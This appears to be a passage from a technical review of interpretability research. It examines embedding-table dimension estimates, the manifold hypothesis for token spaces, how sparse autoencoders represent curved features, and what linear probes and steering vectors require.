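Quemy also re-examined a finding by Kataiwa and colleagues that the dimension of Pythia's embedding table grows with model size. The table below shows dimension estimates based on each token's five nearest neighbours.

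| Parameters | All embeddings | Without the shortest tenth | All scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 410 million | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2.8 billion | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9 billion | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 billion | 122 | 17 | 17 |

As a control, Quemy instead removed a random tenth of the embeddings in the four smaller models, which slightly raised the estimates. For Pythia-160M, removing just the shortest 1 per cent lowered the estimate from 27 to 11. After the shortest tenth had been removed, putting back a random quarter of it raised the estimate from 10 to 26. The correction removes most of the original growth, which was more than fourfold. The corrected estimates still rise from about 10 to 17, though Quemy describes them as flat.

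The effect also appears in newer models. It was large in 8 of the 11 tables in Quemy's main comparison. For example, removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings reduced the estimate from 63 to 20 for Kimi K3 and from 71 to 18 for GLM-4.7. The estimate for Gemma-4, whose embeddings all have the same length, stayed at 13.

In GPT-2, the estimate for the whole table hardly changed (from 15 to 13), although many estimates for single tokens fell sharply. This is because the table's estimate is a harmonic mean, which gives little weight to high values, so it can be reasonable even when the estimates for some tokens are very unreasonable. If half the tokens had a dimension of 10 and half had 1,000, the harmonic mean would be only about 20.

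These results greatly weaken the argument from varying dimensions. After Quemy removed the short vectors and divided each table into regions of up to 800 tokens, the typical region's estimated dimension was within about 10 per cent of the whole table's. A small group of unusual tokens could still go undetected in regions of this size. The estimator also understates differences between high dimensions. On artificial data with true dimensions of 40 and 80, it gave 28 and 45.

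The test formally rejected three of the 4,000 GPT-2 tokens before the removal and two after it, so the short vectors are probably not the cause of the rejections. Quemy treats the rejections as genuine and leaves them unexplained, but three in 4,000 is no more than a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance.

### A table made of pieces

Before the formal test existed, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, used the same plots to argue that the embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral form stratified spaces, which are made of smooth pieces. They first tried their estimator on circles, spheres and discs, and it gave nearly the right dimensions. In the embedding tables, they treated every bend between two straight parts of a plot as a sign that the space was not a manifold. This criterion is too strict, as the ribbon shows, and the later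 bundle test corrects it by counting only upward bends.

Their clearest example was the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit. Most of these digit tokens lay close together, and their median dimension was about 16, against 498 for the other tokens. But the 498 comes from a table that still includes the short vectors. Quemy's median of 41 suggests that the gap is much smaller, though Quemy did not measure the two groups separately.

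The short vectors may also explain a strange result for Llemma. Robinson, Dey and Chiang's estimates of its dimension at small radii had a median of 4,096, the same as the number of coordinates. Robinson, Dey and Sweet had noticed that, for each token they plotted, the nearest 100 or so tokens were all at the same distance, which makes the curve vertical. They suspected that rounding was the cause and excluded these neighbours, which gave a median dimension of about 10.

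Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) later interpreted the same pattern as a high-dimensional sphere around each token, in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*. A simpler possibility is that the tokens all share the same 100 neighbours, a group of short vectors. If so, the radius of each apparent sphere should be close to the length of the token's own embedding. Quemy's study did not include Llemma, but this prediction would be easy to check on that model.

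### Words with several meanings

If some tokens are singular, one possible reason is that a token has a single embedding for all its meanings. Suppose meanings lie on a smooth sheet, with river banks in one place and financial banks in another. Giving both meanings of "bank" the same embedding would mean gluing those two places together at one point. Near that point, the result would look like two sheets that touch only there, so it would not be a manifold. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius proposed this connection between singularities and polysemy in 2020, for an older kind of word embedding.

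Robinson and colleagues find some support for the polysemy explanation among the tokens for which they reject the bundle hypothesis. "Affect" and "monitor" can both be nouns or verbs, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. But most common words have several meanings, so a few examples are weak evidence without a comparison to other tokens. The same list includes "Malaysian", "laughable" and "Thankfully", which are not obviously ambiguous, and does not include "bank". Robinson and colleagues also write that rejections are more frequent at larger radii, as they would expect from polysemy, but their totals are 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

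Comparing Llemma and Mistral is more informative, because Robinson and colleagues report that the two models have identical sets of tokens. Ambiguity is a property of the language, so if it caused the singularities, many of the same tokens should be irregular in both models. Yet none of the tokens that the paper spells out for Llemma appears in its list for Mistral. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training shapes each model's embedding table in a distinctive way. Chance rejections would also produce this lack of overlap, since two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from 32,016 would rarely share any.

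Other aspects of the table do seem to reflect the language. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that tokens with low estimated dimension often have closely related neighbours, while tokens with high estimated dimension do not, and that the geometry around a token is similar across language models. A conference poster by Robinson and colleagues shows that the lowest peak in GPT-2's dimension estimates contains numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, which also form circles and helices in activations. The highest peak contains mostly word fragments. These results suggest some connection between meaning and local geometry, but they are not evidence that ambiguous words are singular.

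### Whether context can remove a singularity

Robinson and colleagues use a lemma about products to answer the objection that a singularity in the table might not matter because the words around "bank" make its meaning clear. The product X × Y of two spaces contains every pair of a point from X and a point from Y. If T is the token space, T × T contains every sequence of two tokens, and Tʷ contains every sequence of w tokens. According to the lemma, if X and X × Y are both manifolds, Y must be one too.

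Suppose that T is not a manifold but Tʷ⁻¹ is. Adding one more token gives Tʷ, which by the lemma cannot be a manifold, because T would then have to be one too. The sequence space could therefore be a manifold for at most every other length, so longer contexts would never remove singularities permanently.

This is correct for simple singularities. In the product of a figure eight with a line, four half-planes meet along an edge, so the singular point becomes a line of singular points instead of disappearing.

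As a general statement about topological manifolds, however, the lemma is false. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space, which is not a manifold although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Taking X to be the line and Y to be the dogbone space gives a counterexample. The proof fails because it relies on the projection from X × Y to Y being a submersion, which is a smooth map whose derivative reaches every direction in the target. The projection can be a submersion only if Y is already a smooth manifold, which is what the lemma is supposed to prove.

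The lemma becomes true if X and X × Y are both manifolds in the sense of smooth surfaces inside the space of coordinates. The proof can then use the other projection, which sends each pair (x, y) to x. Moving x while keeping y fixed produces every direction in X, so this projection is a submersion whatever Y looks like. By a standard theorem, the pairs that a submersion sends to the same x form a smooth manifold. Those pairs are a copy of Y, so Y is smooth.

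The repaired lemma fits the test, since both assume a smooth surface, but it establishes only that a space is not smooth. Such a space may have only a crease, like the corner of a square, rather than a pinch or a change of dimension. The lemma also applies only to lists of token embeddings before the first layer, so it does not establish whether the activation for "bank" is singular once the model has processed "river".

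### From the table to the output

To connect the table to a model's behaviour, Robinson and colleagues offer a second theorem. It assumes that the token space lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension d, called the bounding manifold. If a prompt has w tokens and the model has ℓ coordinates per token, they conclude that singularities reach the output when one observes m output tokens, with

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w.

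The first condition ensures that the output has enough dimensions to hold a copy of the space of prompts. Two curves in a plane often cross, but in three dimensions they usually don't. More generally, a shape of dimension k usually doesn't cross itself in a space of more than 2k dimensions. Prompts of w tokens form a space with up to wd dimensions, and m output tokens provide mℓ coordinates, so the requirement is mℓ > 2wd.

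For Mistral, Robinson and colleagues use w = 4,096, ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, which gives

2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96.

The condition therefore holds with 97 or more output tokens. For GPT-2, w is 1,024, ℓ is 768 and d is 389, so the condition requires 1,038 output tokens. It fails because the context has only 1,024. With Quemy's corrected dimension of 41, GPT-2 would need only 110 output tokens, so the condition would hold.

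The values of d are medians over tokens, but the bounding manifold has to contain every token, including those with higher estimates. If d were 220, Mistral's upper quartile, the condition would require 441 output tokens, which is still well within the context. It would fail only if d were 2,048 or more.

More seriously, the theorem covers only "generic" transformers. Its proof relies on a theorem by Robinson, Dey and Kushner, who prove the result for a residual subset of all the smooth functions that a model could compute from its input. A residual subset is one that contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Such a subset is large in one sense but can still exclude every case of practical interest. The irrational numbers, for example, are a residual subset of the real numbers, yet every finite floating-point number is rational. Trained transformers are also a very special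 family of functions, with a fixed architecture and finitely many weights, and the theorem does not show that any of them belongs to the residual subset.

The proof also simplifies how models generate text. It treats the output at each step as a point that varies smoothly with the input and then becomes part of the next input. A real model selects one token from its vocabulary and feeds that token's embedding back in. A small change in the probabilities may leave the selected token unchanged or replace it with a completely different one. Robinson, Dey and Kushner's theorem also allows only the last token of the prompt to vary. Robinson, Dey and Chiang say it extends easily to whole prompts by using a bounding manifold of higher dimension.

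Even if the theorem applied to Mistral, it would not show that the outputs are unstable. Under the theorem, the output contains a topological copy of the prompt space, which may be stretched. A singular point would therefore still be singular in the output, but a small step near it could still cause only a small change, just as a path through the crossing of a figure eight has no sudden jump. Instability would require the model to stretch small input differences into large output differences, and the theorem does not measure stretching. For the actual finite embedding table, a topological copy means only that different prompts give different outputs.

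### An untested prediction

Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt should be less stable. They leave testing this to future work. In their poster, they go further and say the second theorem implies that these instabilities persist under longer contexts and fine-tuning. But the theorem does not compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and the different lists for Llemma and Mistral suggest that training can change which tokens are irregular.

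In the closest experiment, Robinson, Dey and Kushner used Llemma to test how much of the table's shape can be recovered from outputs alone. They gave the model each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt and sampled responses repeatedly. For each of the first 30 positions in the response, they recorded the probabilities of the three most likely tokens. They treated the resulting 90 numbers as a new embedding of the prompt token.

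The dimensions they estimated from these numbers were mostly around 10, close to the dimensions in the original table at larger radii. Tokens with very few neighbours in the table also had unusually low dimensions in the new embedding. The embedding table therefore measurably influences Llemma's responses. But the experiment did not compare the stability of responses to regular and irregular tokens. Robinson, Dey and Kushner conclude that tokens near each other "result in similar responses", as one would expect from a stable model.

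A direct test would compare irregular tokens with control tokens in otherwise identical prompts, make small changes to the wording, and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. The controls would have to match the irregular tokens in frequency and embedding length, because tokens that were rare in training can cause strange responses for reasons unrelated to singularities. Land and Bartolo developed a detector for such tokens and confirmed its candidates by prompting the models. Quemy found that 50 of the 97 tokens they confirmed in GPT-2, and all 36 in Pythia-6.9B, had embeddings among the shortest tenth.

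## Sparse autoencoders when features are curved

Sparse autoencoders usually work on activations instead of the embedding table, and their results depend mainly on the shape of individual features. If a model represents the weekdays as a circle, an autoencoder has to describe that circle with atoms, each of which is a single direction. The training objective and the encoder, which selects the active atoms, determine how many atoms it uses and whether researchers can recover the circle from them.

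### What the training objective assumes

In the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of atom i in an activation x is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned probe vector and cᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as

x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the atom's direction and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

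‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for length and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Including the length of dᵢ in the penalty prevents the network from evading it with small strengths and long directions.

The formula for x′ assumes that activations are sums of directions, and the penalty assumes that only a few directions are active at once. Each atom has a single nonnegative strength, so its contribution always lies on one ray. No term in the objective encourages grouping the atoms that represent the same feature.

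Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 in a plane. If only one atom may be active at a time and the error must stay below 0.1, each atom covers the points up to 5.7 degrees on either side of it, so the circle needs 32 atoms. Keeping the error below 0.01 takes 315 atoms. But if two atoms may be active together, four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly.

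In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general lower bound on the number of atoms needed to represent a feature. If the feature occupies d dimensions and at most k < d atoms can describe it at once, the number needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With three dimensions and one atom at a time, reducing the error to a tenth raises this minimum about a hundredfold. The bound applies to features whose values cover a whole range of directions in their subspace, as the points of a sphere do, but not to a thin curve that winds through it.

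The problem remains even when enough atoms can be active at once, because adding atoms to the dictionary can reduce the penalty. To rebuild the point (0.71, 0.71), the atoms pointing right and up each need a strength of 0.71, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. A new atom along the diagonal can rebuild the point at strength 1, with a penalty of λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when λ is small enough, adding any such extra direction lowers the best achievable loss, even though the original atoms could already rebuild every point. Spreading one feature over several atoms is called feature splitting. Their proof covers the penalty above but not TopK autoencoders, which have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

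### How the encoder limits what an atom can detect

The encoder, which computes the strengths, adds further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies them for three common designs by working out where in activation space an atom can be active. With ReLU, an atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU replaces the cut-off at zero with a learned threshold, but the boundary is still flat. With TopK, an atom is active in a set of wedges where its score is among the k highest.

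An atom responds to one concept and nothing else only if the region of inputs that activate it matches that concept. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of atoms for every input.

When the days of the week lie on a circle and all have strength 1, a threshold of 0.8 on the inner product with Tuesday's direction isolates Tuesday, as in the earlier example. But Monday at strength 2 has an inner product of 1.25 with that direction, more than the 1 that Tuesday has at strength 1. If strengths range from 1 to 2, no flat boundary can separate Tuesday from its neighbours. TopK instead ranks the atoms against each other, and for this Monday input, Monday's atom scores 2 and Tuesday's scores 1.25.

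In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a companion article, Hindupur and colleagues found the predicted failures on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms poorly detected a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, and TopK had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than its k. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures an activation's distance from each of a set of learned points and converts the distances into weights that add up to 1. SpaDE avoided both failures and also did well on a small transformer trained on formal languages and on the image model DINOv2.

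Bhalla and colleagues prove, however, that when two features are added together, learned points of this kind represent combinations of the features rather than the features themselves. Seven weekdays and five levels of formality would need 35 points, one for each combination such as "formal Tuesday", instead of 12 atoms. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE accounted for about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with at least 84 per cent for every conventional design they tried.

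### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues then asked how conventional autoencoders represent a curved feature. They describe three outcomes for a feature that lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions. In capture, one fixed group of at most k atoms can rebuild every point of the feature to within a chosen error. In shattering, each atom covers its own patch of the feature, and different points activate almost entirely different atoms. In dilution, nearby points share many of their atoms, but no group of k atoms can rebuild the whole feature to within the chosen error.

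Capture is provably possible if the list contains k atoms that span the feature's subspace and the overlap μ between any two atoms in the list, the absolute value of their cosine, is less than 1/(2k − 1). Under these conditions, if the autoencoder rebuilds the feature with a small error, an idealised decoder that uses the same atoms captures it with an error of similar size. The limit on overlap is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve that needs six dimensions, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

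The limit comes from the idealised decoder's first step, which picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of k correct atoms of length 1, and the largest strength is a. The inner product with the strongest correct atom is at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the other correct atoms can reduce it by at most μa. The inner product with a wrong atom is at most kμa. The decoder therefore always picks a correct atom first if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

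The theorem shows that a good list of atoms makes capture possible, but it doesn't show that training will find one. An autoencoder that has split a circle into 32 patches violates the theorem's condition, because neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.98. The idealised decoder also chooses atoms one by one and can give them negative strengths, while a ReLU encoder can't do either. With only positive strengths, a plane needs at least three atoms to cover it, because two atoms can reach only the wedge between them.

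To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of the shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at a time.

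The autoencoders used the same atoms for unrelated surfaces when very few atoms were active, and spread each surface over redundant atoms when many were. They captured the surfaces best with about four active atoms, but this was still a compromise, because four atoms cannot span four surfaces, which together need about ten dimensions (2.6 each on average).

To test a real model, the researchers trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a list of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They used five designs: the standard penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active atoms over a batch) and Matryoshka (which also trains smaller parts of the list to rebuild activations without the rest). For features such as weekdays, temperature, age and colour, they added atoms one by one, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how well the group rebuilt the feature.

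The fit kept improving as atoms were added well beyond the number of dimensions the feature occupied, so the autoencoders were in the dilution regime. The reported curve averages over features and designs, so some designs may not have diluted some features. Bhalla and colleagues write that, in dilution generally, the group of atoms is often ten times larger than the number of dimensions. The ban on negative strengths could not explain a gap that large, since two atoms per dimension, one for each sign, would be enough.

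Each atom can still make sense on its own. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Among the atoms for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Splitting years this way may be reasonable, because models also represent ordinary numbers with a circle of period 10. An autoencoder that separates digit from decade fails the test for capture, but it may have found two features where the researchers assumed there was one.

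### Putting the pieces back together

If atoms cover only parts of a feature, researchers can try to regroup them after training. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each activation, they set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and to −1 if it is not. They then fit

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ reflects how often atom i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together when all the other atoms stay the same, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they have no direct link. For example, atoms for "snow" and "ski" might be correlated only because both often accompany an atom for "winter". Their coupling would then be zero.

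In capture, the atoms of a feature are active together, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, the atom for Monday is inactive when the atom for Tuesday is active, so the couplings are negative. The method therefore groups atoms by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, and keeps the groups in which the atoms' strengths vary mostly in a few dimensions. It recovered the surfaces in the artificial data. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

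Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four simpler measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings revealed the three groups, but so did one of the simpler measures, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. The test therefore does not show that the couplings are necessary. The similarity of the atoms' directions did not reveal the groups, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the circle of weekdays in GPT-2.

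The method also ignores how strong each atom is. A list of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million possible couplings, and the method can discount a shared cause only if some atom represents it. The method is least reliable in dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix and the groups have no clear boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues found real autoencoders in this regime, and they call regrouping a workaround.

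In independent tests, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, similarly report little success in recovering curved features from autoencoders trained on image models, using several methods including the Ising approach. On artificial data with 128 known features, two other regrouping methods recovered an average of 60 and 65 per cent of a feature's variance, compared with 36 per cent for single atoms. When some features tended to occur together, the two methods recovered only 41 and 59 per cent, because they can group separate features that often co-occur as parts of one feature.

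### Whether curved features use up the atoms

Splitting might be harmless if it only made lists longer. But the number of atoms is limited, and those that describe a common curve in ever finer detail aren't available for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of dividing atoms between features. They assume that each atom serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the total loss is

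Σ pᵢL(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and L(nᵢ) is its loss when it has nᵢ atoms.

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one atom, and extra atoms represent additional features in order of frequency. A curved feature can benefit from many atoms. Suppose one occurs in 1 of every 100 activations, and its thousandth atom lowers the loss on those activations by 0.001. The average loss over all activations then falls by 0.00001. Learning a simple feature that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 activations, and reducing its loss from 1 to 0, would lower the average by the same amount. The autoencoder would therefore give the curve its thousandth atom before learning any simple feature rarer than that.

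In the general case, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n atoms is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of atoms. If β is smaller, it grows only as the number of atoms raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many atoms finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

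Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem. On artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured β at about 0.05, low enough to cause it. But when the feature's strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two atoms per dimension, one for each sign. The weekday example suggests that this happens because a flat boundary cannot isolate one patch of a curve when strengths vary, so a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder cannot use finely spaced atoms. The researchers tested only these two encoders, and TopK, which separates by angle, may still have the problem.

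Their estimate of α is also doubtful. In Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, atom frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the autoencoders would be outside the harmful regime, at least over the range they measured. Atom frequencies also may not match feature frequencies.

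The atoms' directions provide more direct evidence. If many atoms covered one curve, their directions should be very close together. In a Gemma 2 2B layer, neighbouring atoms were more alike than random directions, but few were nearly identical. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. The researchers examined one of these autoencoders further and found that none of those neighbours was ever active. Gemma Scope's autoencoders therefore do not appear to use most of their atoms to cover a few curves.

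### Scaling from layer to layer

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether geometry affects the reconstruction error itself. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the exponent α in n^−α, which describes how quickly the error falls as the number of atoms n grows. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) An exponent of 0.18, the value researchers had found for a layer of GPT-4, means that using ten times as many atoms reduces the error by about a third.

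The exponent varied between layers, and longer lists helped less where the activations had a higher estimated dimension or curvature. The curvature estimate measures how far neighbouring activations depart from a flat plane. When the researchers predicted each layer's exponent from the other layers in the 9B model, estimated curvature accounted for 87 per cent of the variation and estimated dimension for 74 per cent. These measures also predicted the exponents of whole blocks of unseen layers better than any formula based on depth alone.

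Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of dimension and curvature by training TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the longest list, explaining 51 per cent of the variation compared with 23 per cent for dimension. The autoencoders rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly.

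However, these measurements concern the whole cloud of activations, not individual features. Sums of straight features also form creases, like the spine of the book described earlier, so the curvature estimate for Gemma could be high even if no feature were curved. The artificial data do not settle this, because each dataset contained a single smooth surface instead of a sum of features. Most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, and the training budget varied with size. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor on the error for only six layers, and they leave open whether it would persist with unlimited atoms, as the name "wall" implies.

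### Wrong geometry or wrong objective

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain several known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Training an autoencoder twice can give different sets of atoms because there are many ways to divide the same curve. Steering with one atom can fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic labels can mislead because each atom covers only part of the feature. On this reading, autoencoders work roughly as intended, and the mistake is to interpret atoms one at a time.

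Alternatively, the problem may lie in the training objective, in which case it would arise even if every feature were straight. In absorption, for example, an atom for words that start with S may fail to activate on "snake" because a more specific atom has taken over its role. Suppose "starts with S" has direction (1, 0) and "snake" has direction (0, 1), so the word "snake" gives the activation (1, 1). With unit-length atoms, the L1 penalty is 2λ for two separate atoms but 1.41λ for a single atom along the diagonal. Merging the two features for this word therefore lowers the objective, even though both are straight.

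Other results support this reading. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data entirely from straight directions, yet three of their four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them. The theorem on splitting does not depend on curvature either. A feature that fills a flat disc creates the same incentive to split as one on a circle, because both take values in more than one direction.

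The best evidence for the geometric reading comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who compared autoencoders of different designs. The autoencoders' atoms matched poorly overall, but the strengths they assigned to points on a particular curve were organised in much the same way. The lists of atoms therefore preserve the same shape but divide it into different pieces, which is an argument against treating unstable lists as arbitrary. But any autoencoder that reconstructs the points of a curve accurately has to keep them in order, so some agreement is expected under either reading.

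Weak results on practical tasks are harder to attribute to curvature. Bhalla and colleagues cite work showing that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, and that autoencoders are of limited use for probing. When the better method uses a single direction, a linear description of the feature existed and the autoencoder didn't find it. Curved features make splitting worse and can explain some of the instability, but the autoencoder's training objective is the more general cause of both.

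### Autoencoders with larger units

Several recent designs change both the geometry and the objective by replacing the single direction with a block, a small group of directions that switch on together. The encoder ranks each block by its combined length, which is √(f₁² + f₂² + f₃²) for a block with strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, and keeps only the k longest. On a circle, the points (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, so the ranking no longer favours a separate atom for the diagonal. Strengths within a block can also be negative.

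*Structuring Sparsity* tested three versions on artificial sums of curved and straight features. Single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each feature, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder. In the image model InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and ordinary atoms each covered only a narrow range. In DINOv3, another image model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

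The best evidence from language models comes from Dalili and Mahdavi. Their design, SASA, also penalises unnecessary dimensions within a block. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2 small. All four had 24,576 directions and about 120 active strengths per token, and SASA arranged these in blocks of six. The table compares SASA's result with the best result from the three ordinary designs.

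| Measure | Best ordinary design | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictive performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First letters fully absorbed by other atoms | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in families such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which family member is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA suffers less from absorption and keeps related values together, but it loses three to four times as much of the model's predictive performance, and its blocks are harder to describe in words. The family comparison favours larger units because it compares a whole block of six directions with single atoms. With blocks of two, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to that of the best ordinary design. The first-letter test is more convincing because it scores individual directions for every design. Its result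 also supports the second reading of the failures, since changing the objective reduced absorption for features that nobody has shown to be curved.

Blocks can also combine distinct features. One SASA block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, though each kind occupied its own region within the block. In Mistral 7B, a single block held the months in a circle in calendar order. Adding a vector within this block raised the probability that the model would name a month next from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent, while a random vector of the same length raised it to 5.9 per cent. This shows that the model uses the block's directions, but not that it uses the circle, because the vector made months in general more likely.

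Blocks do not stop features from being split either. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests on artificial data, blocks recovered 77 per cent of the variance of the average feature, whether or not features tended to occur together. This was far better than single atoms, but many features were still divided between two blocks in nearly perpendicular directions. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the failures came from training rather than the features. A new selection rule, which makes blocks with overlapping directions compete during training, raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 per cent.

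The same study found that when every block had three dimensions, a single block could combine up to three unrelated straight features. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions should have solved this, but the researchers tried four training methods and none worked, apparently because features that start out in the wrong block get stuck there. In the image models CLIP and DINOv3, most features were still spread over several blocks.

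## Linear probes and steering vectors when features are not straight lines

Probes and steering vectors avoid some of the problems of sparse autoencoders because the researcher chooses one feature in advance instead of training a network to find them all. Both methods rely on a single direction. A probe only has to use that direction to tell activations apart, which it can do perfectly even when the feature is curved. Steering is a much stronger requirement, because the vector has to move activations to the right place from wherever they start.

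### What a probe needs

A linear probe needs a flat boundary between the activations that have a property and those that don't. For a finite set of activations, this boundary exists unless some weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second. Neither group has to lie on a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a surface shaped like a spiral ramp. If the property depends only on how far along one axis a point lies, a flat cut across that axis separates the groups, however much the surface twists.

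In the earlier example, the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. A straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest, so a linear probe can detect the weekend. The probe can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days or, as explained earlier, recover a day's number.

Reading two dimensions instead of one solves both problems. One probe reads the first coordinate, another reads the second, and together they give the angle. An activation of (−0.22, 0.97) is at 103 degrees, two steps after Monday, so the day is Wednesday. Doubling the activation's length doesn't change its angle, so this method doesn't confuse a strong Monday with a Tuesday, as a single threshold could.

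Several probes can also cover a longer curve. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution. As the mean varies from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations lie along a curve. The researchers trained nine probes together, one for each mean in steps of 50, and took the mean whose probe scored highest as the answer. Accuracy rose from 87 per cent at the earliest layer to 99 per cent at the last.

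A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse on pairs of higher means. The researchers attribute this to curvature, but it could also happen if the means were represented along a straight line. A probe with a fixed threshold at 325 would put 650 and 700 on the same side, so it would do no better than chance on that pair.

### Directions the model does not use

A probe can also succeed by relying on information that the model does not use. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) when a feature is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent, and later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe with direction (0, 1) classifies every activation correctly. But changing the second coordinate from −1 to 1 reverses the probe's classification and has no effect on the model's output. The probe still works as a monitor as long as the two coordinates agree. If unusual text or further training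 makes them differ, the probe's classification will match the coordinate that the model does not use.

GPT-2 may be a real case, since it represents weekdays in a circle but can hardly do arithmetic with them. Braun reports what looks like another case in Llama 2-7B-Chat, where a linear classifier fully separated the activations even for behaviours that steering barely affected. However, Braun trained the classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more coordinates than activations, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, so the result doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours.

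### What a steering vector needs

If v is the steering vector and F(h) is the model's score for the desired behaviour at activation h, then F(h + v) − F(h) should be the same for every h, or at least always positive. This can fail if the feature is curved, because adding v may move some activations to the wrong place. It can also fail when the feature is straight and v moves activations to the right place, because the later layers may still respond differently from one text to the next.

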